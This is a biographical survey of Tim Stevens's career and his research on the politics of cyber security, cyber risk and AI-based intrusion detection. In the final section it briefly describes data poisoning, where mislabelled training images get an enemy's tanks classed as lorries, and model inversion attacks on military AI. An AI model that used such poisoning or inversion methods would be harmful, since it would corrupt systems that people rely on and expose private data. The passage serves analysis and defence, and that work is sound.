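# Tim Stevens: career and work on cyber security at King's College London

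## Education and posts at King's College London

Tim Stevens is a British scholar of cyber security, the protection of computers, networks and the people who depend on them from attack, theft and failure. He is Professor of International Security in the Department of War Studies at King's College London. He starts from politics and strategy, studying who attacks whom over computer networks and what governments do about it, whereas an engineer would start from software flaws or network design. The opening description of his second book, *Cyber Security and the Politics of Time* (2016), ties the term to the protection of states and citizens against the misuse of networks for war, terrorism, economic espionage and crime. This is narrower than everyday usage because it covers only deliberate acts and leaves out technical breakdowns.

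War Studies departments study war using methods from other disciplines, chiefly history and political science. King's College London founded its department in February 1962 and admitted the first students that September. Its staff now work on topics as varied as historical warfare, gender, and migration and borders, according to King's College London's *Lecturer in Intelligence Studies* (2026), a job advertisement. Cyber security fits there because many of the attackers are states, and the department studied espionage and war long before anyone did either by computer. In King's College London's *New King's MA equips students to tackle global cyber security challenges* (2023), Stevens listed the threats as cybercrime, commercial and strategic espionage, and the role that offensive cyber operations now have in national security strategy and war. Such operations, also known as cyber effects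 operations, add, delete or alter data on others' systems to produce a physical, virtual or cognitive effect.

### Degrees

Stevens received a BA in archaeology from University College London in 1996. His three later degrees are from King's College London, which lists a thesis title for each. His MA thesis, *Second Life and Death: Political Violence and a Virtual World* (2009), was about Second Life, an online world whose users move about as animated figures. He received an MRes, a master's degree by research, in 2010 with the thesis *Reading Power in UK Cyber Security*, and a doctorate in 2013 with *Cyber Security and the Politics of Time*.

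He wrote his doctoral thesis in War Studies on a studentship from Britain's Economic and Social Research Council, and later credited David Betz with guiding it to completion. According to *Dr Tim Stevens*, a profile by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, in the thesis he examined how elite understandings of time and history shape the politics of cyber security. For example, an official who expects a digital catastrophe, or who compares every new intrusion to a past surprise attack, is likely to want different policies from one who does neither. He developed the thesis into his 2016 book.

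### Early research on online radicalisation

Around the time of his MA, Stevens was also a researcher at the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation and Political Violence (ICSR), a partnership between King's and institutions in the United States, Israel and Jordan. He and its director, Peter Neumann, wrote ICSR's *Countering Online Radicalisation*, a policy report on what a liberal state should do when extremists use the internet to win people over to violence. In January 2008 the British Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, had declared that the internet was "not a no-go area for government", and ministers were looking at ways to take extremist material out of circulation. The research ran from June 2008 to early February 2009 and included nearly fifty interviews with people in industry, government and civil society, and two workshops at King's. ICSR launched the report in London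 on 10 March 2009.

Stevens and Neumann thought that ministers had misread how people become extremists. They argued that the internet could speed up the process by supplying vivid images, connecting like-minded strangers and making extreme opinions seem normal, but that it seldom radicalised anyone on its own. Their main example was Hamaad Munshi, a teenager from Dewsbury in the north of England who was convicted in 2008 of possessing material useful for terrorism. Munshi had collected bomb-making instructions and spent hours online with other would-be fighters. But he had first met his recruiter, Aabid Khan, through a mutual friend at the local mosque, and Khan then groomed him.

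The report then reviewed technical ways to keep people away from extremist material. A government can order a website's removal only if the company that stores it, or the registry that controls its name, is within its jurisdiction, and the owner can move the site abroad. Internet providers can instead filter requests. The cheapest method is to block every request for a blacklisted numerical address, but many sites may share one address, so this also blocks harmless ones. Scanning all traffic for forbidden words is expensive and also catches sites that argue against extremism. BT had found a fair compromise in Cleanfeed, which it introduced in June 2004 to block images of child sexual abuse. Cleanfeed compares each request with a list of suspect addresses, then passes only the matches to a second machine that checks the individual page. This limits both the cost and the accidental blocking,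 but Cleanfeed still needs a blacklist and does not cover chat rooms or instant messages.

A government might also press search engines to make extremist sites harder to find. To test whether this would help, Stevens and Neumann searched Google for "jihad" and sorted the first 100 results. They found 27 blogs, 14 of them hostile to jihad, 19 news sites, and a lot of music, film and humour. They considered one result problematic. They admitted that the experiment was small and imperfect, but it was consistent with their view that people hear of such sites from other people.

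They worried most about the blacklist, for political reasons. Outsiders can work out what is on a blacklist by probing the filter, and once the contents are public, the list becomes a guide to what the government doesn't want people to read. This matters less for child abuse images, which hardly anyone defends and almost every country outlaws, than for extremist material, which has supporters. A list made up mostly of Islamist sites could persuade British Muslims, who overwhelmingly opposed violence, that the state was restricting their speech in particular.

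Stevens and Neumann wanted only a small number of takedowns, aimed at the worst British material and paired with prosecutions to deter its producers. Their other proposals were social: an Internet Users Panel to give complaints about online content more force, better teaching of media literacy, and an independent fund with seed money for grassroots projects against extremism. Stevens's own *Regulating the 'Dark Web'* likewise argues that technical regulation is difficult and may drive forums deeper underground or alienate their users, so educating and empowering online communities could have more success. He also contributed a chapter on new media and counter-narratives to *Countering violent extremist narratives*, a collection by de Graaf, Alonso and colleagues.

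Stevens and Neumann had better evidence against blanket blocking than for their alternatives. They had no trial showing that media-literacy lessons or a users' panel kept anyone from violence, and they inferred the merits of education largely from the defects of filters. Also dated is their 2009 premise that radicalisation through the internet alone was rare, which they saw no reason to expect to change soon. In *Regulating terrorist content online*, Watkin and Whittaker describe how Islamic State later spread propaganda across online platforms and how the Christchurch attack was streamed live on Facebook. With so much of the material now held by a few large companies, the difficulty of reaching a host abroad presumably matters less than it did. Even so, Watkin and Whittaker say only that removal seems an intuitive goal at first glance, before discussing its trade-offs.

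None of this was yet cyber security in the usual sense, and the report explicitly excluded attacks on computers. But its glossary counted the people who use networks as part of cyberspace, an idea that recurs throughout Stevens's later work. In 2023, he said the most important challenge in cyber security was to provide security to everyone affected by digital change.

### Posts and titles

Stevens was a Teaching Fellow at King's from 2013 to 2015 and at Royal Holloway, another college of the University of London, from 2015 to 2016. He returned to King's as Lecturer in Global Security in 2016 and became Senior Lecturer in Global Security in 2019. These dates come from The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public.

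His next promotion, in the 2021–22 round, made him Reader in International Security, changing both his rank and the subject in his title. King's College London announced it in *Fifty SSPP academics awarded academic promotions* (2022). In the older British system, a reader ranks between a senior lecturer and a professor, roughly equivalent to an associate professor elsewhere. The title "Reader in Global Security", which sometimes appears beside his name, combines the titles of two different posts. According to the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence (KCSI), he then had a year of research leave from September 2022.

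Stevens was probably promoted to professor in 2026, but possibly earlier. A book published in July 2026 still listed him as Reader, though publishers often settle such descriptions months ahead. By November 2026, his King's College London staff profile, *Professor Tim Stevens*, listed him as Professor of International Security.

He also has two administrative jobs, as Director of Students and Culture and as Associate Dean for the Doctoral School in the Faculty of Social Science and Public Policy, to which War Studies belongs. He supervises five doctoral students and is not taking new ones. Outside King's, he holds fellowships and visiting positions in London, Paris and Madrid.

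### The Cyber Security Research Group

Stevens has done much of his work at King's through the Cyber Security Research Group, an interdisciplinary body within War Studies. According to King's College London's *Cyber Security Research Group*, the Group covers subjects ranging from cyberwar and military strategy to the protection of critical infrastructure, digital surveillance, cybercrime and espionage. Its members include academics and doctoral students, some of them from outside War Studies. The Group aims its work at government, business, the security agencies and the press as well as other scholars.

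The Group runs seminars and panels and occasionally publishes policy papers. Recent events have covered what happens inside a ransomware incident (ransomware is software that locks an organisation's data until it pays), the Chinese Communist Party's ties to criminal networks, and careers in cyber security for social scientists. In March 2026 the Group published a white paper on National Health Service hospital trusts, King's College London's *Building NHS Resilience to Ransomware* (2026). It attributes the trusts' exposure partly to uneven use of existing security controls, and identifies the main constraint as more often cultural than technical or financial. Hospitals have a strong habit of thinking about patient safety, but they have not fully extended it to their digital systems and tend to leave cyber risk to the IT or purchasing department. The Group exists to study questions such as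 why a trust with the means to install security controls has not done so.

King's also has a Cybersecurity Centre, whose name is easily confused with the Group's. Its researchers come from across the university: Informatics, War Studies, Defence Studies, Digital Humanities and the Policy Institute. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, recognise it as an Academic Centre of Excellence. King's College London's *King's Cybersecurity Centre* lists four themes: the security of and through artificial intelligence, human-centred security, formal security (the use of mathematical methods to check that systems behave as they should) and strategic security. Only the last directly overlaps with the Group's interests. Some people belong to both, including Aybars Tuncdogan, a specialist in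 digital innovation at King's. His biography, Dark Reading's *Aybars Tuncdogan*, places the Centre in Informatics and the Group in War Studies.

The Conversation calls Stevens the Group's founder, and King's records him as its head from 2017. The founding date is unclear. King's College London lists under the Group a project that Thomas Rid and Richard Overill ran from March 2013 to August 2014, before Stevens had a lectureship, but it may have been filed there later. He later shared the leadership. The International Risk Podcast's *Dr Tim Stevens* introduces him as co-director, and RUSI's *Dr Monica Kello* gives the same title to Kello, a War Studies lecturer who works on cyber strategy and conflict and came to King's from Leiden University. By December 2026 Kello was sole Director, according to King's College London's *Dr Monica Kello*. Stevens's profile still links to the Group but lists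 no office for him there.

Stevens also had a large part in bringing cyber security into the department's teaching. He was the course convenor when King's opened applications for an MA in Cyber Policy and Strategy in May 2023. King's had offered single modules on cyber security for years, but he said students wanted more, many because they hoped to work in the field. The university billed the degree as the first of its kind in the United Kingdom. Stevens described its aim as a "solid non-technical grounding" that puts social and political aspects first. Students learn how cyber security developed and how it works through risk management, diplomacy and military strategy. They also study privacy and human rights, take part in simulations, meet practitioners and write a dissertation. Stevens expected some graduates to enter government or the armed forces and others to become threat analysts,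 risk managers or journalists.

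## Books on the politics of cyber security, 2011 to 2026

### Power in cyberspace

Stevens published his first book, *Cyberspace and the State* (2011), while still a doctoral student. His co-author was David Betz, a War Studies colleague who had written on how insurgents use the internet. By then hackers had disrupted online banking in Estonia and defaced government websites in Georgia, and malicious software called Stuxnet had interrupted Iran's nuclear programme. Some strategists feared that state-backed hackers or terrorists could go further and cripple a networked society with a single attack.

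Betz and Stevens were sceptical of the alarm about computer attacks, which they compared with earlier periods when new technologies and foreign threats had frightened governments. They expected such attacks to accompany other kinds of pressure more often than to defeat a state on their own. Stevens still held this view in 2016, when he wrote that no overt cyber war between states had yet occurred but that states would use their offensive capabilities for strategic ends, in diplomacy as well as in war.

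Betz and Stevens also argued in the book that power in cyberspace is more than the ability to attack. They adopted the political scientists Michael Barnett and Raymond Duvall's classification of power into four forms. Compulsory power is direct coercion, as when attackers take a bank's website offline to make the bank change its conduct. Institutional power works through the bodies that set rules, so a state that can steer the organisations that write internet standards has this kind of power. Structural power comes from the positions people and firms occupy relative to one another. For example, a company that owns a network can set terms that its users have to accept. Productive power shapes what people believe and how they see each other, for instance by turning "hacker" into a word for a criminal. A government could be strong in one form and weak in another, and a group with no territory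 could have some of each. Their example of coercion without a state was Anonymous, a loose collective of online activists that was trying out digital pressure on an unprecedented scale.

### Territory and disease

Officials often think about computer networks by comparing them with older things. *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security* (Betz and Stevens, 2013) examines two of the most common comparisons, cyberspace as territory and malicious software as disease. It uses a model from the American strategist Martin Libicki, who divides cyberspace into a physical layer of machines, a syntactic layer of software and protocols, and a semantic layer of information and ideas. A comparison may fit only some of these layers.

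The word "cyberspace" compares the internet to territory. The comparison fits how people experience the internet, and politicians find it useful. Britain's 2010 national security strategy described the country as a geographical and virtual centre of global activity, which recalls its past as a maritime trading nation. A minister who thinks of cyberspace as being like the sea in the age of sail can quickly see why a trading country should want its routes protected.

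Betz and Stevens thought it misleading to call cyberspace a "global commons" like the oceans or Antarctica. Nobody owns the high seas, but some person, company or country owns every part of the internet's physical layer, and nearly all of it lies within the borders of a state. Engineers can also change the geography of cyberspace by switching off hardware and rewriting software. Betz and Stevens were also uneasy about treating cyberspace as a place apart from the real world, because its users live in the real world. Cyber security is a fairly clear job if cyberspace means only machines and code, but that definition leaves out propaganda, protest and recruitment to violence, while a definition that includes users and their ideas takes in the biggest problems but makes it hard to say what falls outside cyber security. They called this a core dilemma and did not claim to have solved it.

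The comparison with disease goes back at least to 1970, when the writer Gregory Benford used the term "computer virus". A student named Kraus explored it in a thesis at the University of Dortmund in 1980, and the computer scientist Fred Cohen later defined a computer virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself. The comparison is partly accurate, since both kinds of virus are coded information that does nothing without a host. Ideas such as quarantine and immunity have also helped specialists slow the spread of malicious software. In 2010 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, drew on the comparison to propose a programme of "cyber public health".

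The comparison with germs hides the fact that people write computer viruses, usually for money or because they oppose somebody. A government that thinks only of infection may clean the machines without looking into the quarrel that led to the attack. Betz and Stevens admitted that this point was unlikely to impress security professionals.

They found military language in both comparisons, and China's "Great Firewall" is an example of how such language can mislead. Some writers had argued that the firewall made China safer from cyber attack than the more open West. Betz and Stevens replied that it was meant to slow the arrival of ideas that might weaken consent to the regime. It protects the semantic layer but does little to protect the other two layers.

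GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, paid for part of this research, including two workshops at King's, and a US Defense Department grant paid for some of the rest. The article makes a good case that each comparison fails when taken too far. It gives less evidence that any particular government chose a worse policy because of such a comparison.

### The digital Pearl Harbor

Historical events are another source of comparisons, and they feature heavily in *Cyber Security and the Politics of Time*, the 2016 book that grew out of his doctorate. Stevens starts from the observation that security is always about the future, because people accept restrictions and expense now to prevent harm later. Anyone who can describe the future persuasively therefore has influence over policy now. He argues that the officials, companies, soldiers and commentators in the field share a view of the present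 as uniquely fast and the future as heading for catastrophe, and that they look to the past mainly for warnings.

His fullest example is the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor", which refers to Japan's attack on the American naval base in December 1941 that brought the United States into the Second World War. In 1991 Winn Schwartau, an American security specialist, warned in a magazine of "an electronic Pearl Harbor", repeated the warning to a congressional subcommittee and published a novel about one. By 1997 the phrase was the most common analogy in American military planning. It had gone stale by 2011, but Leon Panetta, the American defence secretary, revived it in 2012 in a speech to business executives. He described simultaneous attacks on critical infrastructure, combined with a physical attack, that would cause loss of life and leave the nation in shock.

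Stevens shows how comparing a future cyber attack to Pearl Harbor makes it feel certain. The familiar name makes an abstract danger easy to picture. Ordinary intrusions then look like early signs of the larger attack, and each new incident makes it seem closer. Because Americans remember Pearl Harbor as a disaster that struck an unprepared country, the comparison also lets the speaker assign blame in advance. The senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins did this in 2012, writing that the day of the attack would live in infamy "because we knew it was coming". The 1941 attack is certain because it has already happened, but comparing a future attack to it is not evidence that the future attack will happen.

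There is also a hint of longing in the idea. In 2003 the journalist Scott Berinato listed what a true digital Pearl Harbor would require. It would have to:

- disable the back-up systems;
- spread from one network to the next;
- last for weeks;
- exploit a weakness that investigators identified only afterwards;
- turn out to have been entirely avoidable.

Some people expect that public anger after a catastrophe would force companies and governments to improve security. Stevens compares this reasoning with religious ideas of apocalypse, in which destruction ends a corrupt world and begins a better one. People who reason this way dread the catastrophe but believe nothing less will bring reform.

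Many critics had already called the analogy inaccurate. John Arquilla, an American defence analyst, thought Germany's assault on Atlantic shipping in 1942 was a closer match. Stevens was more interested in why politicians kept using a comparison whose faults they presumably knew. Jason Healey of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, gave a fairly candid answer when he defended Panetta: after two decades, shouting "fire" no longer got anyone's attention. But the phrase relies on American memory for its effect, and Stevens doubted that it would stir audiences elsewhere in the same way, even among allies, who are more likely to remember Pearl Harbor as the event that brought the United States into the war.

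Stevens concedes that nobody can trace a definite causal link from the analogy to the growth in American spending on cyber security. He also notes that many policymakers think further attacks are inevitable but a catastrophe is preventable, so they see the future as more open than the slogan implies. His account of how the phrase persuades is therefore convincing, but his account of its effects is more speculative. King's proposed that Stevens's book count double in Britain's 2021 assessment of university research, though the university had an interest in rating it highly. Booksellers also use praise calling the book "excellent and very timely" to sell copies.

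### Productive pessimism

Stevens did not consider fear of catastrophe foolish. In a 2018 article he wrote about John Herz (1908–2005), a scholar of international relations best known for the "security dilemma", in which a state arms itself to feel safe, its neighbours feel threatened and arm in turn, and all end up less secure. Herz also believed that modern conditions, above all nuclear weapons, put human survival at risk. Other scholars have often dismissed him as an incorrigible pessimist.

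Stevens thought that people who read Herz as believing extinction was unavoidable had misread him. Herz called for "survival research", in which scholars from many disciplines would work together on the dangers facing humanity, and he would have had no reason to propose it if he thought extinction was unavoidable. Stevens traces Herz's position to his idea of time. Realists, who see international politics as a struggle for power, tend to think that history repeats itself and that war will always return. Liberals tend to think that history moves forward and improves. Herz thought that it moved forward with no guarantee of improvement. Extinction would be final, since no later cycle could reverse it, but it was not yet certain.

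Stevens calls this outlook "productive pessimism". It means taking the worst outcome seriously and treating it as a reason to work on the political and moral obstacles to avoiding it. A fatalist may judge the danger the same way but sees no use in acting. Stevens and Nicholas Michelsen, another colleague at King's, broadened the subject in their edited collection *Pessimism in International Relations* (2019), which separates pessimism from fatalism and cynicism and treats it as a respectable position in political thought. The weakness of productive pessimism is that it only makes sense if the obstacles can be overcome. Herz believed they could be, but a pessimistic temperament is not evidence that he was right.

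### Whose security

Around this time Stevens also published on artificial intelligence in cyber security and edited volumes for NATO and RUSI. His next sole-authored book, *What Is Cybersecurity For?* (2023), was a short introduction for general readers. In it he argues that politics matters as much as technology because people disagree about the purpose of cyber security. Individual users, whole societies, states and the international system all need security, and what protects one can expose another. He had made the related point in 2016 that cyber security at home may mean insecurity abroad.

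In an article published alongside the book, Stevens (2023) wrote that every state with offensive cyber capabilities will tend to use them, including the states that lead international efforts to clean up cyberspace. He considered countries such as Britain and the United States fairly restrained in their operations. But less restrained governments can cite those operations to justify doing the same, or accuse the West of militarism while denying their own attacks. Both responses make it harder to agree on rules that would protect everyone else. A capability a government acquires for national security may thus make ordinary users in many countries less safe, though they had no part in the decision.

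Companies make many of the other decisions. Stevens points out that few firms want to pay for security if others will get the benefit for free, so they sell insecure products cheaply and in huge numbers. Regulation is weak in most countries, and customers seldom demand better security. The millions of Britons whose records were stolen from the credit company Equifax in 2017 had little say in how it protected those records.

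Stevens wrote that cyber security "just isn't working", then corrected himself to say that it was not working well enough. He offered no easy fix and said that anyone who did was "selling snake oil". He also said that we cannot know whether respondents to a World Economic Forum survey were right to suggest that a cyber catastrophe was coming within two years.

The publisher promotes Stevens's book with six endorsements from other academics. The one from Amir Lupovici of Tel Aviv University is a useful guide to the argument because it highlights the point that strengthening one form of security can weaken another.

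### Two logics of cyber risk

If nobody can eliminate cyber threats, organisations have to decide which ones to accept. Stevens said most organisations had moved to a "risk mindset", in which they prepare for the worst, build resilience, buy insurance and train their staff. Cyber risk, in this sense, is harm that could come from depending on digital systems and that people assess, price, insure and manage.

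He examined the idea more closely with Sarah Backman, a scholar of security studies, in *Cyber risk logics and their implications for cybersecurity*, published in a special section of *International Affairs*, volume 100, issue 6 (2024). Backman had studied the European Union's cyber security policy and found it moving from the language of risk towards that of threat.

Backman and Stevens place cyber risk on a scale from ordinary risk management to security politics. In ordinary risk management, an organisation estimates how likely various harms are and how severe they would be, then decides what it can tolerate. In security politics, leaders name an enemy, say that survival is at stake and ask for exceptional powers. Scholars had mostly studied security politics, although most cyber security work is routine.

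Between the extremes, Backman and Stevens identify two ways of reasoning, which they call logics. "Risk as uncertainty", which is closer to ordinary risk management, treats risk as not knowing what will happen to the things an organisation cares about, whatever the cause. "Risk as potential threats", which is closer to security politics, treats risk as dangers that have not yet materialised, such as a hostile group that could attack but has not done so. They call this second logic a "bridge" because it lets people move from the calm vocabulary of risk to the urgent vocabulary of security without noticing much change.

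They tested the idea in an exploratory case study of British risk policy and guidance, and found signs of both logics, including within individual organisations. The study supports the claim that the two logics coexist in written policy and guidance, but these documents alone cannot show which one managers follow when they divide a budget.

A large water company illustrates the difference. According to the Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Drinking Water 2025*, companies that supply 200,000 people or more must assess the risks to the computer systems that run their pumps and valves. They have sent the Inspectorate an annual return since 2018, and they map their resilience against the capabilities of possible attackers. This approach treats risk as potential threats, because the company starts with how skilled an adversary is and then works out whether its own defences would hold. It will probably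 spend money on monitoring its network and want government intelligence about who is interested in attacking water companies.

The same company could start with the water supply. An attack, a faulty update or a flood might each make the control system fail and leave customers without water. In *Cyber attacks are ‘unavoidable’… how do utilities cope?* (2026), a Faversham House trade article about British utilities, one commentator asks whether ten people sent to a treatment works could turn on the pumps by hand. He also warns that a company whose whole supply failed could not provide enough bottled water. This approach treats risk as uncertainty, and it leads to manual controls, spare parts and practice drills.

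A sensible company will do some of both, and a pump with a manual switch is useful under either logic. The two logics differ in who decides whether the company has done enough. Under risk as uncertainty, its directors can set a level of disruption they are prepared to accept, but under risk as potential threats, the standard rises whenever the attacker improves, and the state has a stronger claim to set it. *Dealing with uncertainty in cyberspace* (van den Berg, 2024) describes risk management as only one of five common reactions to uncertainty.

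### Real losses and social construction

Stevens had been working on a longer treatment of the subject since at least March 2023. In a talk that month, announced in the University of Westminster's *Cyber riskscapes* (2023), he discussed four ways an organisation can handle a cyber risk. It can avoid the risk by not connecting a system, accept it, mitigate it with better defences, or transfer it to somebody else, usually an insurer.

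In *Cyber Risk*, Stevens (2026) examines such practices in settings from company boardrooms to international affairs, with chapters on business risk management, insurance, resilience and geopolitics. Bristol University Press made the book free to read online. According to RISCS's *New BUP ‘Shorts’ on digital responsibilities and cyber risk*, it was among the first in a series edited by two senior members of RISCS, a British research institute for the social side of cyber security where Stevens is a project fellow. One of the book's themes is "governmentality", the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for the ways authorities get people to govern their own conduct. For example, a small firm may not be legally required to back up its data every night, but it will do so if its premium depends on its answer to a question about backups in an insurance questionnaire.

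Debi Ashenden of the University of New South Wales and Dennis Broeders of Leiden University endorse Stevens's book on its cover, and both describe cyber risk as socially constructed. One objection is that cyber risk has a market price, which makes it look no more constructed than the risk of fire. Insurers pay claims in money, and one that sets its premiums too low will eventually go out of business.

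Stevens put the cost of cybercrime at trillions of dollars a year and wrote that it does significant harm to its victims. He studies the social and political reasoning behind the business of managing cyber risk, and how that business affects people and places. He accepts that the losses are real, but argues that people decide which losses to count, who should bear them and what a customer must do to qualify for insurance.

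Talesh's *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (2025) gives him some support. Talesh calls insurers "symbolic regulators" and describes how they sell risk management services along with their policies, so they try to change the behaviour they are pricing. In one case, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after NotPetya, malicious software that Western governments blamed on Russia, crippled its computers in 2017. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the policies excluded acts of war, and an appeal court in New Jersey ruled against them in 2023. The two sides disagreed about whether the attack counted as war, which data on past losses could not have settled.

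The objection limits the claim. Insurers can choose their categories, but if they choose badly they lose money and have to revise them. Cyber risk is constructed in the sense that people could have divided and assigned it differently, but some of those alternatives would have bankrupted the insurer.

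## Artificial intelligence in cyber security, 2020 to 2026

Most of Stevens's writing on artificial intelligence (AI) is about the everyday job of spotting intruders on a computer network. In *Knowledge in the grey zone*, Stevens (2020) asked how that job changes when software that learns from data does part of it. The "grey zone" is hostile activity between states or their proxies that stays below the threshold of armed conflict. Spies, criminals and soldiers all operate there, and network defenders often can't tell at first which they are facing.

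### From signatures to anomalies

The older way to catch malicious software is signature-based detection. A security firm records a distinctive pattern from each known example, and a program compares incoming traffic with the stored patterns. This still works well on software that has been caught before, but it fails against software that changes its appearance every few seconds, because the new form matches no stored pattern.

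Defenders have therefore turned to anomaly-based detection, in which software learns what is normal for a particular network, keeps updating that baseline, and flags departures from it. Stevens's examples are an employee active at odd hours of the night and a sudden jump in transfers of sensitive data, neither of which need involve malicious software.

Spam filters had used learning software since the 1990s, but computer security researchers had long distrusted AI because they wanted orderly systems and its behaviour was hard to predict. Once attackers began to adapt quickly, defences that could also adapt looked more attractive. In a 2019 survey by the technology consultancy Capgemini, 61% of firms said they could not detect breaches without AI. The British security company Darktrace sold its product as an "Enterprise Immune System", a version of the disease comparison that Stevens had examined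 with Betz.

Stevens's first concern is how the software defines "normal" behaviour, which it does by monitoring employees, customers and, in government, citizens. The organisation using the software decides how much deviation to tolerate, depending on its appetite for risk and how many staff it has to investigate alerts. The "insider threats" these systems are meant to detect include whistle-blowers as well as leakers and disgruntled employees. The software may flag a nurse who copies records to expose negligence in the same way as a thief.

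He then relies on Claudia Aradau, Professor of International Politics at King's, and Tobias Blanke, who argued in 2018, writing about intelligence and counter-terrorism, that agencies with too much data look for information they can act on, which is not necessarily good or truthful. They also noted that an anomaly is only a measure of distance: the software treats each person or event as a point, and the suspicious points are the ones far from the rest. Discrimination is harder to identify because no written rule names a suspect group, even though the lack of such a rule sounds fair. And because the software recalculates the distances continuously, often out of the analysts' sight, there is no fixed category for anyone to challenge in public.

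Stevens asked who now does the thinking in cyber security, borrowing the phrase "delegation of thought" from the theorist Nick Srnicek. An analyst who chooses among responses proposed by a machine is formally in charge, but Stevens doubted whether that counts as being "in the loop", the usual term for keeping a person involved in an automated decision. He expected that opaque machine calculations would also leave managers and regulators with fewer opportunities for meaningful oversight. He thought the stakes were highest in military targeting and digital intelligence. He ended with a warning from Lewis Mumford, an American critic of technology, against starting any automatic process that one has no power to stop.

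### Why analysts want more automation

The pressure to delegate comes partly from the volume of false alerts. As an illustration, with figures that are not Stevens's, suppose a network records 1,000,000 events in a day, 10 of which are attacks. A detector that catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else produces 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 true alerts and 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 false ones, so about one alert in a thousand is real. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take more than a hundred analysts a full working day.

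Catching every attack would hardly help, since it would add only a tenth of an alert. Even a small error rate produces many false alerts when there are nearly a million harmless events. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000. In 2021 the European Science-Media Hub, a European Parliament service for journalists, described security teams that dealt with thousands of alarms every day and suffered from "alert fatigue".

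The obvious remedy is a second program that sorts the alerts before anyone reads them. Suppose it dismisses 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones.

| Stage | Attacks | Harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| Events on the network | 10 | 999,990 |
| Alerts from the detector | about 10 | about 10,000 |
| Alerts that reach an analyst | about 9 | about 100 |

One or two people can now get through the day's alerts. But the second program dismissed about 9,900 alerts that no person will read, and one of them is probably a real attack. The team is much better off than before, but it has handed over nearly all its decisions about what deserves attention. Stevens was describing this trade-off, and it is easy to see why a sensible manager would accept it.

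### Usefulness and truth

Stevens concluded that AI in technical cyber security puts operational efficiency ahead of truth. This is too strong as a general description. A false alert wastes an analyst's time and makes the next alert easier to ignore, so a team that wants useful alerts has a good reason to want true ones.

The team can also check how well its detector works. An investigation often establishes whether there was an intruder, so the team can measure what share of alerts were real and what share of confirmed intrusions the detector caught. It can also stage attacks and count how many the detector flags. Aradau and Blanke were writing about counter-terrorism, where plots are rare and an agency may never learn whether a suspect would have acted. Computer intrusions usually leave better evidence, since an engineer can take a malicious file apart and see what it does. Their argument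 is therefore somewhat weaker when Stevens applies it to cyber security.

It holds up better for new kinds of attack. A score against confirmed intrusions covers only attacks that somebody has recognised. Analysts mostly investigate what the detector has flagged, so an attack it misses may never be counted, and a team can have an excellent score while an intruder remains undiscovered. Staged attacks also help less here, because their designers draw on methods they already know.

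The baseline for normal behaviour can also be wrong from the start. In The International Risk Podcast's *Hybrid Threats, Critical Infrastructure, and the Changing Landscape of European Security*, recorded in late 2025, Stevens described North Korean operatives who used AI-generated CVs to get remote IT jobs at Western companies. They receive valid credentials, though they "never set foot inside the building". An anomaly detector would learn such an employee's habits as normal and might flag nothing until the employee did something new.

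Some of his argument holds however accurate the detector is. A detector may correctly flag a download as unusual, but managers, and perhaps a court, have to decide whether the company should treat a whistle-blower as a threat.

Stevens accepted that there were few grounds for thinking AI inferior to human intelligence, and noted that human analysts are prone to groupthink, prejudice and too much respect for experts. He concluded that neither people nor AI should produce intelligence about threats alone. This is sound, though it leaves open how much a person must check for the review to be meaningful.

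### Strategy and blame

Stevens was more measured in a 2021 interview for the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion*. He described, as an extreme case, an algorithm left alone to find its own patterns and construct its own threats, with no innate way to test them against justice, ethics or even common sense. He said that people set and adjusted the parameters of most systems.

Stevens was "relatively confident" that AI informed strategic decisions in cyber security but did not make them. People with legal and constitutional authority still decided whether to publicly blame a foreign state for an attack and how to respond, and he thought that was right. He thought machines might come to help in important ways, but that strategy would "remain an art, not a science". He considered biased AI a bigger problem on the battlefield than in cyber security, because the stakes there were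 generally higher.

This is slightly at odds with his article from the previous year. If an analyst's choice is not fully free because a machine has framed the options, the same could be true of a minister's. A minister who accuses another state relies on evidence filtered by several layers of software, and the events that software dismissed never reach the briefing. Stevens could reply that the minister can still ask for more evidence, or decide to do nothing for reasons that have little to do with computers. That difference is real, but it depends on officials knowing enough about the software to question its results.

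Stevens was more worried about quick decisions at lower levels. The United States had adopted a policy of "persistent engagement", under which its forces continuously contest adversaries' activity on networks instead of waiting for a major attack. Stevens thought that defenders working at that speed were much more likely to let software respond within set limits than to have it only flag threats for a person. If such software disabled a foreign server that it had identified as the source of an attack, and the server also ran a hospital's appointments, the other government might see a deliberate attack on its hospital. Stevens insisted that a state could not excuse an accidental escalation by blaming a machine, so it had to settle beforehand what counts as a decision and who is responsible for it. He was somewhat reassured that states are generally reluctant to escalate skirmishes on networks.

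Stevens praised the European Union for putting law and ethics at the centre of its AI policy, but said it should pay closer attention to military AI, which it seemed unwilling to discuss. National security is the member states' responsibility, so he suggested that the Union help them work through the ethical and practical problems, especially if European forces wanted their systems to keep working with American ones.

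### AI as threat, defence and target

On 29 November 2025, Stevens gave a keynote, *Is AI the Future of Cyber?* (Stevens, 2025), at an online event run by CIOR, a confederation of reserve officers' associations from NATO countries. His slides present AI in three roles, including as a threat and as a defence. They say attackers can use it to scan for weaknesses, exploit them automatically and develop malicious software, while defenders can use it to detect threats and anomalies, repair systems automatically and make better-informed decisions.

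AI is also a target, a subject Stevens had barely touched on in 2020. Armed forces are building it into surveillance, command and weapons, so an enemy has good reason to attack it. One method is data poisoning, which corrupts the examples a system learns from. If an army were training a program to recognise vehicles from photographs, for instance, an enemy could slip in mislabelled pictures to get its own tanks classed as lorries. Another method is model inversion, which uses a system's answers to work out the private data behind it. Stevens listed the possible results as compromised targeting, misinformed commanders and the loss of strategic surprise. He concluded that cyber security was "not just a support function" for military AI.

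On a slide headed "AI safety", he listed legality; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. The list nearly matches the six Principles of Responsible Use in NATO's 2021 AI strategy, in the same order. The only real change is "legality" for NATO's "lawfulness", which means compliance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law. Under the second principle, a human must be clearly responsible for what an AI application does. Governability is, roughly, the ability to step in when a system misbehaves and switch it off if necessary, which is close to Mumford's advice.

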